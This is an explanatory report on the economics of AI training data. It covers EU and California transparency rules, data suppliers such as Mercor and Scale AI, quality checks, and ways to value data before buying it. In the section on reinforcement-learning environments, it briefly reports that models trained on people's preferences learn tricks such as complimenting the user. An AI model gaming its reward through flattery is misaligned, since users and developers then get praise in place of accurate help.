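The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on its market to publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must list large public datasets, describe private ones, and say whether they used data from their own customers. For scraped text, they must name the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) they used and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

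The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August.

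Compliance was very poor at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, including a Microsoft file that may not have been meant as one. More summaries appeared as enforcement approached, but the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the official template asks for them. Many also said they used Common Crawl without saying which version, so a website owner could not work out which pages a model had trained on.

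The lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to lack one. The best grades mostly go to small or open projects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+. One research group assigned these grades using its own scoring method, but anyone can easily check that the website names are missing.

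California's A.B. 2013 also requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that a summary might show an illustrator which dataset to investigate and when the developer collected it. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. A federal judge refused xAI's request to block California from enforcing the law against the company. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. The state argues that the law serves an important public interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

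Both laws could affect prices by helping owners discover that a developer has used their work, which strengthens their position when they ask for a licence. They help dataset buyers much less, because the developer publishes the summary only after choosing and using its data. They also require little disclosure about licensed data. Blankvoort and colleagues note that the image company Bria, which reports training only on licensed material, had relatively little to disclose under the EU template. A photographer negotiating a licence would learn almost nothing from that disclosure about what other sellers had agreed to.

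### Official registration in China

China has gone beyond disclosure by setting up official exchanges where companies can register and sell data. The first opened in Guiyang in 2015, and Shanghai opened its own in 2021. Central government guidelines from December 2022 distinguish the rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to sell products made from it. This could help a hospital, for instance, let a company analyse its records without giving up its other rights to them.

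Registration did not bring the Guiyang exchange the trade its founders forecast. An official certificate can reduce doubt about who may sell a dataset, but the buyer still has to find out whether the data is useful. High turnover would not prove that buyers value the certificate either, since two companies can agree a deal privately and register it afterwards. A better test would be to compare the prices of similar data with and without registration.

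### The case against paying for records

Documenting the origin of data can cost more than the data itself. A $50 rights check adds 1% to the price of a $5,000 book licence, but it costs far more than a stock image that sells for a few cents. The cost is easier to justify for data that many developers share. In *Don't Trust the Label*, 10% of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model trained on unlicensed data acquired a definite licence. Tracing the rights in those few datasets once would help thousands of users, although each might prefer to wait for someone else to pay.

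Small developers may also struggle with disclosure rules that a large company could hand to its lawyers. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, Mullin (2025) makes this objection to another California transparency bill, which the legislature postponed in 2025. The EU's lower limits for smaller companies partly address this objection.

Openness can also hurt large developers. Competitors could use a detailed list of sources to decide what to buy, and copyright owners could use it to decide whom to sue. The European Commission asks for less detail about some kinds of data to protect trade secrets. Longpre and colleagues suggest that growing copyright scrutiny had already discouraged developers from naming their sources. If keeping honest records makes a lab easier to sue, the lab may decide that it is safer not to know where its data came from. Mandatory disclosure reduces the advantage of keeping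 no records only if regulators punish labs that leave sources out.

Finally, data with a clear licence may be less useful. In the 2023 audit, datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use covered an average of 3.4 kinds of task each, compared with 1.7 for those that allowed commercial use. The restricted datasets also drew on a wider range of sources. Part of the difference came from text generated by OpenAI's models, whose terms forbid using it to build competing models. Longpre and colleagues counted those terms as a non-commercial restriction, but acknowledged that the terms might not bind someone who had obtained the text from others. A developer that bought only data with clear commercial rights would have had less variety to train on. It might reasonably have paid extra for a licence to one of the restricted datasets, but even complete records of origin would have been worth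 very little for a dataset that was not useful for training.

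## The case for commissioning data instead of buying it

A buyer that cannot find a dataset with both the right content and clear rights can pay someone to make one. The buyer decides who makes the data and on what terms, so its origin can be well documented from the start. The main argument for commissioning, though, is that when a contract can't define good data precisely enough for a court to enforce, the buyer may get better data by controlling how people make it.

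Aerial photography is a simple example. Quartz reports that existing images come from many contractors whose sensors differ in accuracy, which makes it very hard to train a reliable model on them. The mapping company Spexi instead has more than 10,000 drone pilots fly standardised missions at 80 metres. It is much easier to specify a flying height in a contract than to specify that data must be good enough to guide a robot.

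### Why firms make some things themselves

Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that companies exist because using a market has costs, since someone has to discover the prices and negotiate each contract. An employer avoids some of these costs by hiring a worker who agrees, within limits, to follow instructions. The employer can leave the details until it knows what it needs. This suits AI labs, which often learn what examples they need only when their newest model fails at something. Coase expected a firm to grow until organising one more task internally cost as much as buying it from outside.

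Oliver Williamson explained when market contracts are most likely to go wrong, notably in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He emphasised asset specificity, the extent to which an investment loses its value outside one business relationship. Software that checks answers in one lab's private format is highly specific because no other lab can use it, whereas a lawyer's training is useful to any lab.

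Suppose a supplier could build such software for $1 million and it would be worth $1.6 million to the lab, but nobody can describe it well enough in advance to fix a price. Once it exists, the two companies bargain and split the $1.6 million evenly. The supplier gets $800,000, so it loses $200,000. If it foresees this, it won't build the software. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), treat ownership as a possible solution with its own costs. They define ownership as the right to decide how to use an asset in every situation the contract does not cover. If the lab owned the supplier, it could spend the $1 million itself and keep the whole benefit.

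But suppose the supplier's founders could also spend $200,000 worth of their time finding better experts, which would raise the data's value by $500,000. As independent owners, they could bargain for half of that increase, or $250,000, so the effort would be worthwhile. As the lab's employees, they might get none of it, because the lab would already control the list of experts. On these figures, the lab should own the supplier, because the software produces a net gain of $600,000 and the recruiting only $300,000. If better recruiting added $1.5 million instead, the supplier should stay independent.

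Grossman and Hart assume that anything an owner could audit in a subsidiary, it could also audit in an independent company by agreement. Ownership therefore does not by itself make quality visible, and a lab that wants to inspect a supplier's work can put inspection rights in a contract instead of buying the supplier.

### From specification to payment

Suppose a lab wants its model to review commercial leases. It starts by writing a specification, which describes the leases, the mistakes the model makes and the form of a good answer. For complex work, the specification often includes a rubric that lists the points an answer should cover and the marks for each. The supplier then recruits property lawyers and tests them on sample tasks.

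The lawyers first produce a pilot batch of perhaps 50 tasks. The lab reads these closely and rewrites any instructions that the lawyers have misunderstood. Otherwise, mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. Quartz describes a computer manufacturer that collected data from its machines for seven years before anyone looked at it. Two of the 70 fields had been wrong throughout.

After the pilot, the lawyers produce the main order and the lab runs acceptance tests. These can include searches for copied text, checks by a second expert and trials with the lab's own model. The trials matter for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training strengthens the behaviour that scores higher. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that task.

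Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compare the usual pricing to consulting. If each lease task takes three hours and the lab pays $150 an hour, including the supplier's margin, 2,000 tasks cost $900,000, or $450 each. If the lab rejects a tenth of them, each usable task costs $500. A contract that pays only for accepted tasks moves this loss to the supplier, which will probably want a higher price in return.

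### Catching careless work

Planted questions are tasks with known answers, mixed in so that workers can't tell which they are. Suppose a worker labels 400 items, 20 of them planted, and has to get at least 16 of the planted ones right. A careful worker who is right 90% of the time has about a 96% chance of passing, while a careless one who is right 60% of the time has about a 5% chance. The planted items use 5% of the labelling budget. Using fewer is cheaper but much less reliable. With five planted questions and a pass mark of four, the careless worker passes about a third of the time.

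Supervisors can also give the same items to several people and compare their answers. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others, so many researchers use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Suppose Ana and Ben each mark 20 of 100 chatbot replies as harmful, and 16 of those replies are marked by both. Carl marks all 100 as safe without reading them.

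| Pair | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 92% | 68% | 0.75 |
| Ana and Carl | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Ben and Carl | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Carl's kappa shows that his labels carry no information, despite his 80% agreement. The method would fail if all three labeled like Carl, because they would agree on everything. Planting a few harmful replies would expose them immediately.

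Neither check works as well for expert judgement. Two good lawyers may disagree about a clause, so a low kappa could mean either that someone was careless or that the question was hard. Second opinions are also expensive. One annotation could cost as much as $100 in 2025, according to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). At that price, getting a second opinion on every item in an order of 10,000 adds $1 million, while checking a random tenth adds $100,000.

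### Pay, revenue and prices

Workers' hourly pay varies about two-hundredfold. Many labellers earn about $2 an hour, according to Wharton Human-AI Research. *Feeding the machine* reports that Surge AI, one of the largest suppliers, pays around $30. Mercor says its contractors average $95, according to *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*. Recruiters advertise $170 for specialists in condensed-matter physics and $400 for lawyers, according to PYMNTS.

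Mercor pays two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so it probably charges customers around $142 for an hour of work at the average rate. 茄子, relaying a report by The Information, says Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor forecasts 56% by 2030. At a 33% margin, work with direct costs of $100 sells for $149, and at 56% it sells for $227. To reach its forecast, Mercor would have to charge much more for experts' time or sell more products that need less of it.

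The largest suppliers take in around $1 billion a year. Surge reportedly took in more than that in 2024. Scale AI took in $870 million in 2024 and just under $1 billion in 2025, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026), although its total includes custom AI applications as well as data. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and by June its monthly revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. It raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation in November, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

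Some newer work involves building environments for reinforcement learning. An environment might be a working copy of an accounting program, with tasks for the model to attempt and software that checks the results. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which makes such environments, according to Futurum Group's *Mercor’s Acquisition of Deeptune* (2026).

Building an environment has a large fixed cost, so the price of a task should depend on how many tasks use the same environment. Suppose building the accounting program takes 400 hours at $150 an hour, or $60,000, and writing and checking each task takes four hours, or $600. With 100 tasks, the average cost is $1,200 per task. With 1,000 tasks, it is $660. A supplier that can sell the same environment to several labs could charge each of them less.

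Environments can replace some human ratings. *Feeding the machine* notes that models trained on people's preferences readily learn tricks such as complimenting the user. Such tricks are less likely to work on a program that checks whether the accounts balance. The program may still accept a wrong answer, though, so the buyer has to look for faults in the checking software as well as in the tasks.

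### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. The shares carried no votes, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, and Meta (2025) stated in a quarterly filing that it did not have significant influence over Scale's operations. Meta therefore got little of the control that Grossman and Hart consider the point of ownership. But it also got Wang and roughly ten of his colleagues, whose knowledge of how to produce data may have been worth more to it than the right to direct Scale.

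Meta's lack of votes in Scale did not reassure its competitors. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products, and five people told Reuters that rival developers feared exposing their research plans to Meta. Google, Scale's largest customer, had spent about $150 million there in 2024, about 17% of Scale's revenue. It had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025 but was now preparing to leave. Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back.

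Some of these customers had other reasons to leave. Google had been looking for additional suppliers for more than a year. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was already reducing its work with Scale because it needed more specialised data (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). *Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets Ahead of Share Sale*, by Weinberg and Huang, reports that Scale had also missed its targets for 2024. The deal seems to have accelerated a decline that had already begun in this part of the business.

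Competing suppliers quickly advertised their independence. Turing's chief executive called neutrality "essential", and Handshake's chief executive said that demand had tripled overnight. Both had an interest in saying so, but Google was already talking to several of Scale's rivals.

Scale's total revenue still grew in 2025. That autumn, its finance chief said that both the data and applications businesses were growing (CNBC, *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky*, 2025). By July 2026, Scale expected applications to overtake data within 18 months (Dina, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, 2026). In December, it cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves AI labs. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still names OpenAI and Google among that team's clients, so their break with Scale may not have been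 complete.

Google's ability to leave quickly also weakens the theoretical case for owning a supplier. Two of Reuters' sources said the structure of labelling contracts made a fast exit possible. If a lab can move its work within weeks, neither side has much invested in the relationship, and Williamson's theory would predict that they use ordinary contracts instead of ownership. Ownership makes more sense for specialised tools or for a team that has spent years learning one lab's methods.

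If rivals buy $500 million of data a year from a supplier with a 33% gross margin, driving them all away costs the supplier's owner up to about $165 million of gross profit a year. The owner has to gain more than that from better data or from denying rivals a good supplier. Meta also still needed other suppliers. It was a Mercor customer until March 2026, when it suspended the work after Mercor had a security breach.

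A lab can avoid sharing a supplier by using its own staff. Meta tried this with Applied AI, a unit of 6,500 people that included engineers reassigned to label data. The engineers rebelled, and Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious" (Stan, 2026, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*). IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) reported that Meta also paused a programme that collected training data from its employees after they complained about privacy. These employees had accepted their employer's authority "within limits", in Coase's phrase, and Meta seems to have exceeded what they thought those limits were. The work may also have been a poor use of engineers' time if outside experts could have done it for less.

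### Hidden effort and hidden AI use

Paying by the hour removes the incentive to rush that comes with paying per record, but the buyer then has to worry about how much good work each worker produces. Suppose two experts each charge $100 an hour, and one produces two good tasks an hour while the other produces one. The first expert's tasks cost $50 each and the second's cost $100. The buyer can't see this difference in their hourly rates, and may not see it in their credentials either, since a good surgeon can be bad at writing exam questions.

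Li argues in the Wharton webinar that low pay can make this worse by driving away skilled workers. This is adverse selection among workers instead of datasets. A high rate attracts more good applicants but also more people who exaggerate their experience, so the supplier still has to test them. Commissioning lets the supplier do this before paying for a large order and keep testing them on the job.

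Closer supervision can also change a worker's legal status. Workers are suing Surge and Scale in California, alleging that the companies wrongly classified them as contractors and owe them wages. California generally requires contractors to be free from the hiring company's control over how they do the work. A buyer who commissions data to get that control may therefore have to pay the extra costs of employment.

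A newer problem is that a worker hired for human judgement can paste the task into a chatbot and charge for the full hour. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of workers used AI tools when summarising medical abstracts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Those workers did short, poorly paid tasks, so the rate among lawyers on long contracts could be very different.

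The usual checks can miss workers who use chatbots to write their answers. A good chatbot will answer many planted questions correctly, and workers who use the same one will agree with one another. Their agreement score (kappa) may be higher than that of careful people working alone. A better test uses questions that current models get wrong but qualified experts get right. The supplier has to replace these questions as models improve, and new ones become harder to find. The supplier can also record how people write their answers or ask them to explain their reasoning in a call, but someone has to review the results.

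An expert who drafts a document with an AI model and then corrects its mistakes may produce good data faster. But the buyer may be paying specifically for ideas that its own model does not already have, so the contract needs to state what AI help is allowed.

### Suppliers that work for rivals

A supplier that serves many labs can spread the cost of recruiting and testing experts, and it learns from each job. Mercor works for both AI labs and ordinary businesses, and Foody tells its customers, "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other". The benefit to a lab depends on what the supplier has learned. A better way to interview chemists can help every client without hurting any of them. But if the supplier reuses a rubric that one lab developed to fix a weakness in its model, that lab has helped pay for a competitor's improvement.

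Contracts can forbid suppliers from reusing documents, but it is harder to stop people from using what they remember. A contractor who spends a month grading one lab's answers about tax law learns something about that lab's plans, and may work for another lab the next month. This can happen even if no competitor owns a stake in the supplier.

Suppliers have accused each other of taking secrets. Scale sued Mercor over documents about its customer strategy, but later dropped the case and cannot bring it again, according to Sacra. The security breach at Mercor showed that an attack on a shared supplier can also expose its clients. Osawa reported in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to seek more Chinese model developers as clients. Those plans may make some American labs more cautious about what they share.

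A lab can limit these leaks by dividing a project among several suppliers so that none sees all of it. But it then has to pay for a pilot batch and planted questions at each one, and it gives up some of the savings that made a large shared supplier attractive. Hiring the experts directly may be cheaper for its most sensitive work. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from AI model developers, so it would lose a great deal if many of them decided to do this.

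## Who knows a dataset's quality, and can it be tested before payment?

A buyer that commissions data can watch people make it, but a buyer of an existing dataset has to test it or trust the seller's description. The risk in a sale depends on which side knows more about the data's value. Akerlof's argument about used cars assumes that the seller knows more, but He, Yang and Zhao (2026) argue in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* that the buyer does in the market for pretraining data. A large AI developer can train small models on a sample and predict how the whole dataset would affect a big one. A newspaper knows what is in its archive but cannot run such tests, so it can only guess what the archive is worth to a lab.

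If sellers know more about a dataset's quality than buyers do, buyers offer only a price based on average quality, so owners of good data leave the market. If buyers know more, good data still sells, but often for much less than it is worth.

### How an informed buyer finds bargains

The simplest model in the paper has one buyer and one seller. The dataset is either good or poor, and only the buyer knows which. The buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that just covers the seller's cost of preparing and transferring the data. It offers no more for good data, since the seller accepts the low price anyway.

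This result depends more on bargaining power than on information. A seller that knew its data was excellent would also accept, because the model includes no other buyer. He et al. acknowledge that the accuracy of the seller's information does not affect the result.

It does matter once sellers set their own prices. Suppose a good dataset is worth $1 million to the buyer and a poor one $400,000, half of all datasets are good, and each seller's guess about its own data is right 80% of the time. A seller that guesses "good" has an 80% chance of being right, so it values its data at 0.8 × $1,000,000 + 0.2 × $400,000 = $880,000. A seller that guesses "poor" values its data at $520,000. If sellers charge these amounts, the possible outcomes are:

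| True quality | Seller's guess | Share of datasets | Price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 40% | $880,000 | $120,000 |
| Good | Poor | 10% | $520,000 | $480,000 |
| Poor | Good | 10% | $880,000 | −$480,000 |
| Poor | Poor | 40% | $520,000 | −$120,000 |

A buyer that chose blindly would break even on average. An informed buyer never buys poor data at these prices, and it looks first for good data that its owner thinks is poor, which He and colleagues call "hidden gems". With 20 sellers, there is an 88% chance of finding at least one.

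Competition among sellers doesn't protect them, because it cuts their profit margins and a larger market gives the buyer more mistakes to choose from. Independent certification would help more, because sellers that knew the quality of their data would make fewer mistakes. Competition among buyers would probably help too, but the model has only one buyer. If several labs tested the same archive, the owner could use a high offer from one to decide what to ask of the next.

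### Why the most ambitious buyers should pay most

He and colleagues also argue that good data becomes much more valuable as a developer approaches the frontier of what models can do. They assume that

1 − z = (1/(C + 1))^b

where z is the share of tasks a model can solve, C is the amount of computing and b is the quality of the data. Solving for C gives the computing needed to reach a target:

C = (1 − z)^(−1/b) − 1

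Suppose ordinary data is free and has a quality of 0.5, while better data has a quality of 1. A buyer would pay at most what the better data would save on computing costs.

| Share of tasks solved | Computing with ordinary data | Computing with better data | Most the buyer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 99 | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 9,999 | 99 | 9,900 |

A developer with a modest target would therefore treat data as a cheap commodity, while one aiming for 99% would pay almost any price for better data. This could help explain why labs that can crawl the web for free also pay lawyers to write training examples.

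The rise is so steep because quality is in the exponent. In the table, ordinary data needs three times as much computing as better data at the lowest target and 101 times as much at the highest. In the formula that Subramanyam and colleagues fitted to real training runs, quality instead changes the effective number of tokens, so good data replaces the same multiple of poor data at any scale. A bigger developer would still save more money by using good data, but the ratio would not rise so steeply. For web text, filtering experiments by Mohri and colleagues suggest the opposite trend, since strict filtering helped their smallest model but held back larger ones that trained for long enough. The predicted rise is more believable for data that teaches a model something the web doesn't contain.

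### Which sales fit which assumption

The reversed assumption fits a large lab that buys an existing archive. Anthropic could train on different selections of its scanned books and compare the results, while the used-book dealers who supplied them presumably did not know which titles would help.

Akerlof's assumption that sellers know more about quality than buyers fits a small hospital that buys labelled scans to train one model. The hospital may lack the staff and computers to test the data properly, while the labelling company knows how many seconds its workers spent on each scan. The assumption also fits much commissioned work, even for large labs, because contractors know whether a chatbot wrote the answers they submit.

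Many sales don't fit either assumption neatly. A lab may know better than a forum's owner how much the posts would improve a model, but the owner knows more about whether users agreed to the sale and how many competitors have already bought a copy. The lab can't learn either fact by training a model on the posts. So in the same deal, it could underpay for useful text and overpay for the right to use it.

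### Why sellers may refuse to give free samples

A seller with good data could try to prove it by giving some away. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* asks when sellers would choose to do so. Each seller decides how many free records to offer before a buyer arrives, and so before it knows how accurate its data will be for that buyer's purpose. The buyer uses the spread of the free records to estimate each seller's error variance, σ̄². It then buys only from the seller with the lowest value of

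σ̄² × ψ(c)

where c is the seller's cost per record and ψ(c) is its "virtual cost". This is the cost plus an allowance for the extra money the buyer must pay to stop sellers from exaggerating their costs. If costs are spread evenly between $0.50 and $2, a seller with a cost of $1 has a virtual cost of $1.50.

The buyer chooses the number of records, n, to minimise its error plus what it pays, σ̄²/n + λψn, where λ is the weight it puts on money. The best number is

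n* = σ̄/√(λψ)

Suppose λψ is 0.0001, so its square root is 0.01. A seller believed to have σ̄ = 1 sells 100 records if it wins, and one believed to have σ̄ = 2 sells 200, because the buyer needs more records when each is less accurate. The expected payment is proportional to the number of records, so a seller that proves its data is good can halve its income from a sale.

The more realistic comparison is with a seller that has proved nothing. If the buyer thinks σ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the average variance is 2.5, σ̄ is about 1.58 and the seller sells 158 records. If this seller would have won anyway, free samples that convinced the buyer that σ is 1 would reduce its sales by 58 records. They would also make it more likely to win, because its index would fall from 2.5ψ to ψ. But the seller has to commit before it knows its quality, and bad samples could lose it the whole sale. The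 paper proves that when the gap between good and poor data is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which no seller offers samples, because none would gain by being the only one to do so.

This changes when a seller has many competitors. Suppose each rival that gives the maximum number of samples has a 10% chance of being so cheap, and looking so accurate, that a seller that gives fewer can't beat it. With 10 such rivals, the seller that gives fewer wins at most 35% of the time. With 50, it wins at most 0.5% of the time, but would win about 2% if it also gave the maximum. The paper proves that with enough sellers, the only equilibrium is for everyone to offer the maximum.

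Its simulations suggest that a small number of sellers may be enough. With 10 sellers, full disclosure was the only equilibrium found at every quality gap tested. With five sellers, offering no records and offering two were both stable when the poor data's standard deviation was 140 to 250 times that of the good data. At a ratio of 140, a buyer would need 19,600 poor records to match one good one. Ordinary datasets rarely differ that much, so with five or more sellers, a refusal to give samples probably has another cause, such as fear of copying.

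### Drawing the sample fairly

The theory assumes that free records are a random sample and that the buyer uses them only for evaluation. A seller that picks the sample can show only its best records. The buyer should instead choose record numbers at random after the seller has fixed the contents of the file. A short code computed from the file lets the buyer check later that it received the same version.

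Small random samples are good at finding common faults. If 5% of the records are bad, a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. A sample of 400 can estimate the share of bad records more precisely. If the true share is 20%, the estimate will typically be off by about two percentage points. These figures hold whether the dataset has 100,000 records or 100 million.

Random samples are much worse at finding duplicates. Suppose a seller offers a million records, made up of 500,000 different ones, each included twice. A random sample of 1,000 has only about a 39% chance of containing even one matching pair. The seller could instead provide a code for every record, with identical records getting identical codes. The buyer could then count the repeats without reading the data, and compare the codes with those of its own collection to see how much it already has. Rewording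 a record changes its code, though, so this catches only exact copies.

Sampling also creates a risk for the seller. A buyer using many names could request different samples until it had most of the dataset. One solution is for a third party to draw one random sample and show it to every buyer.

### What a small trial model can tell the buyer

Reading a sample shows whether the records are accurate, but it can't reliably show how much they would improve a model. To estimate the improvement, a buyer can train pairs of small models at several sizes, one with the sample and one without. The buyer can then fit a curve to the differences in performance and extend it to the size of the model they plan to build.

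He and colleagues calculate when such tests are worth their cost. In the example with $1 million datasets, a buyer that wants one dataset and can test all 20 sellers should expect to gain about $436,000 by testing them. With only one seller, the expected gain is $96,000, so testing is easier to justify when a buyer has many sellers to choose from.

These figures are based on the assumption that the tests are always right. The filtering experiments by Mohri and colleagues showed that the ranking of datasets can reverse as models grow. Testing models of several sizes would show the reversal only if it happened within the range tested. A small sample can also make a dataset look better than it is, because a model usually learns more from the first records on a subject than from later ones.

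Keeping the test questions secret guards against a dishonest seller, but the buyer can also cheat by claiming poor trial results to negotiate a lower price. A seller could reduce this risk by letting two competing labs test the same sample.

### When the seller can deliver something worse

*Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller that advertises a good product but may deliver a poor one. The product is a trained model, but much of the reasoning also applies to data. The buyer can pay to test the delivery before accepting it. The seller would always cheat if the buyer never tested, but constant testing would keep the seller honest and so waste the buyer's money. When testing is affordable and accurate enough, the buyer sometimes tests and the seller sometimes cheats in equilibrium.

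Suppose the good product is worth $120,000 to the buyer and costs the seller $60,000 to supply. The poor one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. If the test never makes a mistake, the formulas in the paper give:

| Cost of a test | Highest price the buyer will accept | Chance that the seller cheats | Chance that the buyer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | $110,000 | 10% | 50% |
| $16,000 | $100,000 | 20% | 56% |

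In the first row, a test has a 10% chance of saving the buyer from paying $110,000 for something worth $20,000. The expected saving is $9,000, which equals the cost of the test. The seller earns $50,000 from an honest sale, or $100,000 from a dishonest one that succeeds half the time, so it has no reason to prefer either.

Cheaper tests benefit sellers too, because buyers will pay more when they expect less cheating. If a test costs more than $25,000 in this example, the buyer can't expect to gain from ordering the good product at any price.

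A low price can also remove the buyer's reason to test. In another example from the paper, a poor model is worth 11 and sells for 9, while a good one is worth 1,000 and sells for 10. Testing costs almost nothing. If the buyer orders the good model and receives the poor one, it still gets something worth 11 for 10, so it would not reject the delivery. The seller knows this and always sends the poor one. The buyer therefore orders the cheap model and gives up a much larger possible gain. A price of 20 for the good model would be better for both, because the buyer would then save money by rejecting the poor one, which would make its threat to test believable.

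A buyer that rejects a delivered dataset can still keep a copy, so the test has to take place somewhere the buyer can't copy the data. A model, by contrast, can be tested through an online interface without the buyer receiving it.

### Sealed tests

One way to test data before payment is to use a controlled computing environment run by the seller or a third party. The buyer sends in a program that evaluates the data, and only the score leaves the environment. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* notes that sellers often offer trials of this general kind, in which a buyer can take measurements but can't keep the records.

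*Try Before You Buy* (2020) proposes that marketplaces run each buyer's own algorithm on every dataset separately and report how well it performs. For 20 datasets, this takes 20 tests, while testing every combination would take more than a million. In experiments on synthetic and real data, buyers who saw only these scores chose almost as well as they would have if they had known the result for every combination.

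Like any method that scores datasets separately, this one misses overlap between them, so a buyer that picked the two highest-scoring datasets could end up with nearly identical data. The buyer could avoid this by buying one dataset and then testing the others in combination with it.

A dishonest buyer could steal records by hiding them in the digits of a long score, so the operator should check the program and round the result. A dishonest seller could submit good data for the test and deliver something else, so the code computed from the file is useful here too. The buyer also has to trust the operator with its model and test questions. Special processors can hide both from the operator, but then everyone has to trust the processors.

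### Encrypted appraisal

Cryptography can remove the need for a trusted operator. *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) gives the example of a researcher who wants other companies' phishing emails to improve a detector. She faces the inspection problem because the companies won't share them without an agreement.

Their solution is secure multi-party computation, which lets two parties calculate something from their combined data without showing each other the data. A common method splits each secret number into two random parts that add up to it and gives one to each party. Each party calculates with its own parts, and the two combine their results only at the end.

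Training a model this way is slow, so Xu and colleagues estimate the benefit of the data instead. The predicted fall in the buyer's test loss is proportional to

gᵀH⁻¹d

where g is the model's average gradient on the buyer's test examples and d is its average gradient on the seller's data. H is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. The buyer can calculate gᵀH⁻¹ once without encryption and reuse it for every seller. Only d and the final multiplication have to be secret, so the encrypted work takes about as long as one training pass over the seller's data.

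The team tested the method on small image-recognition tasks and on breast-cancer diagnosis, after deliberately damaging or unbalancing many of the datasets. They compared the encrypted ranking of the datasets with the ranking from training on each one, using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, some 1s and 7s mislabelled | 0.96 |
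| Planes and cars, all datasets | 0.92 |
| Planes and cars, datasets with mostly cars | 0.25 |
| Breast cancer, undamaged data | 0.88 |
| Breast cancer, up to half the labels wrong | 0.84 |
| Breast cancer, a third of the measurements missing | 0.81 |

The third row is the most worrying. The buyer's training data had about 10 planes for every car, so the buyer mainly needed cars. The method could identify a dataset full of planes as less useful, but it could hardly rank the datasets that contained what the buyer needed.

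Encrypted training did better on the digits when the settings were right, reaching a correlation of 1.0, but it took four times as long. A badly chosen learning rate brought the correlation as low as 0.58. Good settings are difficult to choose because nobody can watch encrypted training as it runs. The estimate from gradients avoids this problem.

All these experiments used logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. The number of operations needed to invert H exactly grows with the cube of the number of parameters. For a language model with a billion parameters, that is about 10²⁷ operations, so the method would need an approximation. The method's accuracy on such models is also uncertain, because the derivation assumes a loss function with a single lowest point.

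The encryption keeps the data secret only if both parties follow the rules. A buyer that repeated the appraisal many times with different models might be able to reconstruct some of the seller's records from the scores. To limit this, the parties can choose a threshold in advance and reveal only whether the dataset passes it.

What the parties reveal also affects the price. In the standard version, both sides see the score, so a seller that had underestimated its data would learn how useful it was to this buyer and could raise its price. That would eliminate the hidden gems described by He and colleagues. If the parties reveal only whether the dataset passed, the seller learns much less, so buyers have a reason to prefer this more private version.

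### Can reputation replace testing?

Some buyers can't run any of these tests and have to rely on other people's experience. *The Role of Reputation in Open and Closed Groups* reports a trading experiment with human participants in which a reputation system reduced the lemons problem whether or not traders could return under a new name. Traders gained much more from a good reputation when others were free to change names.

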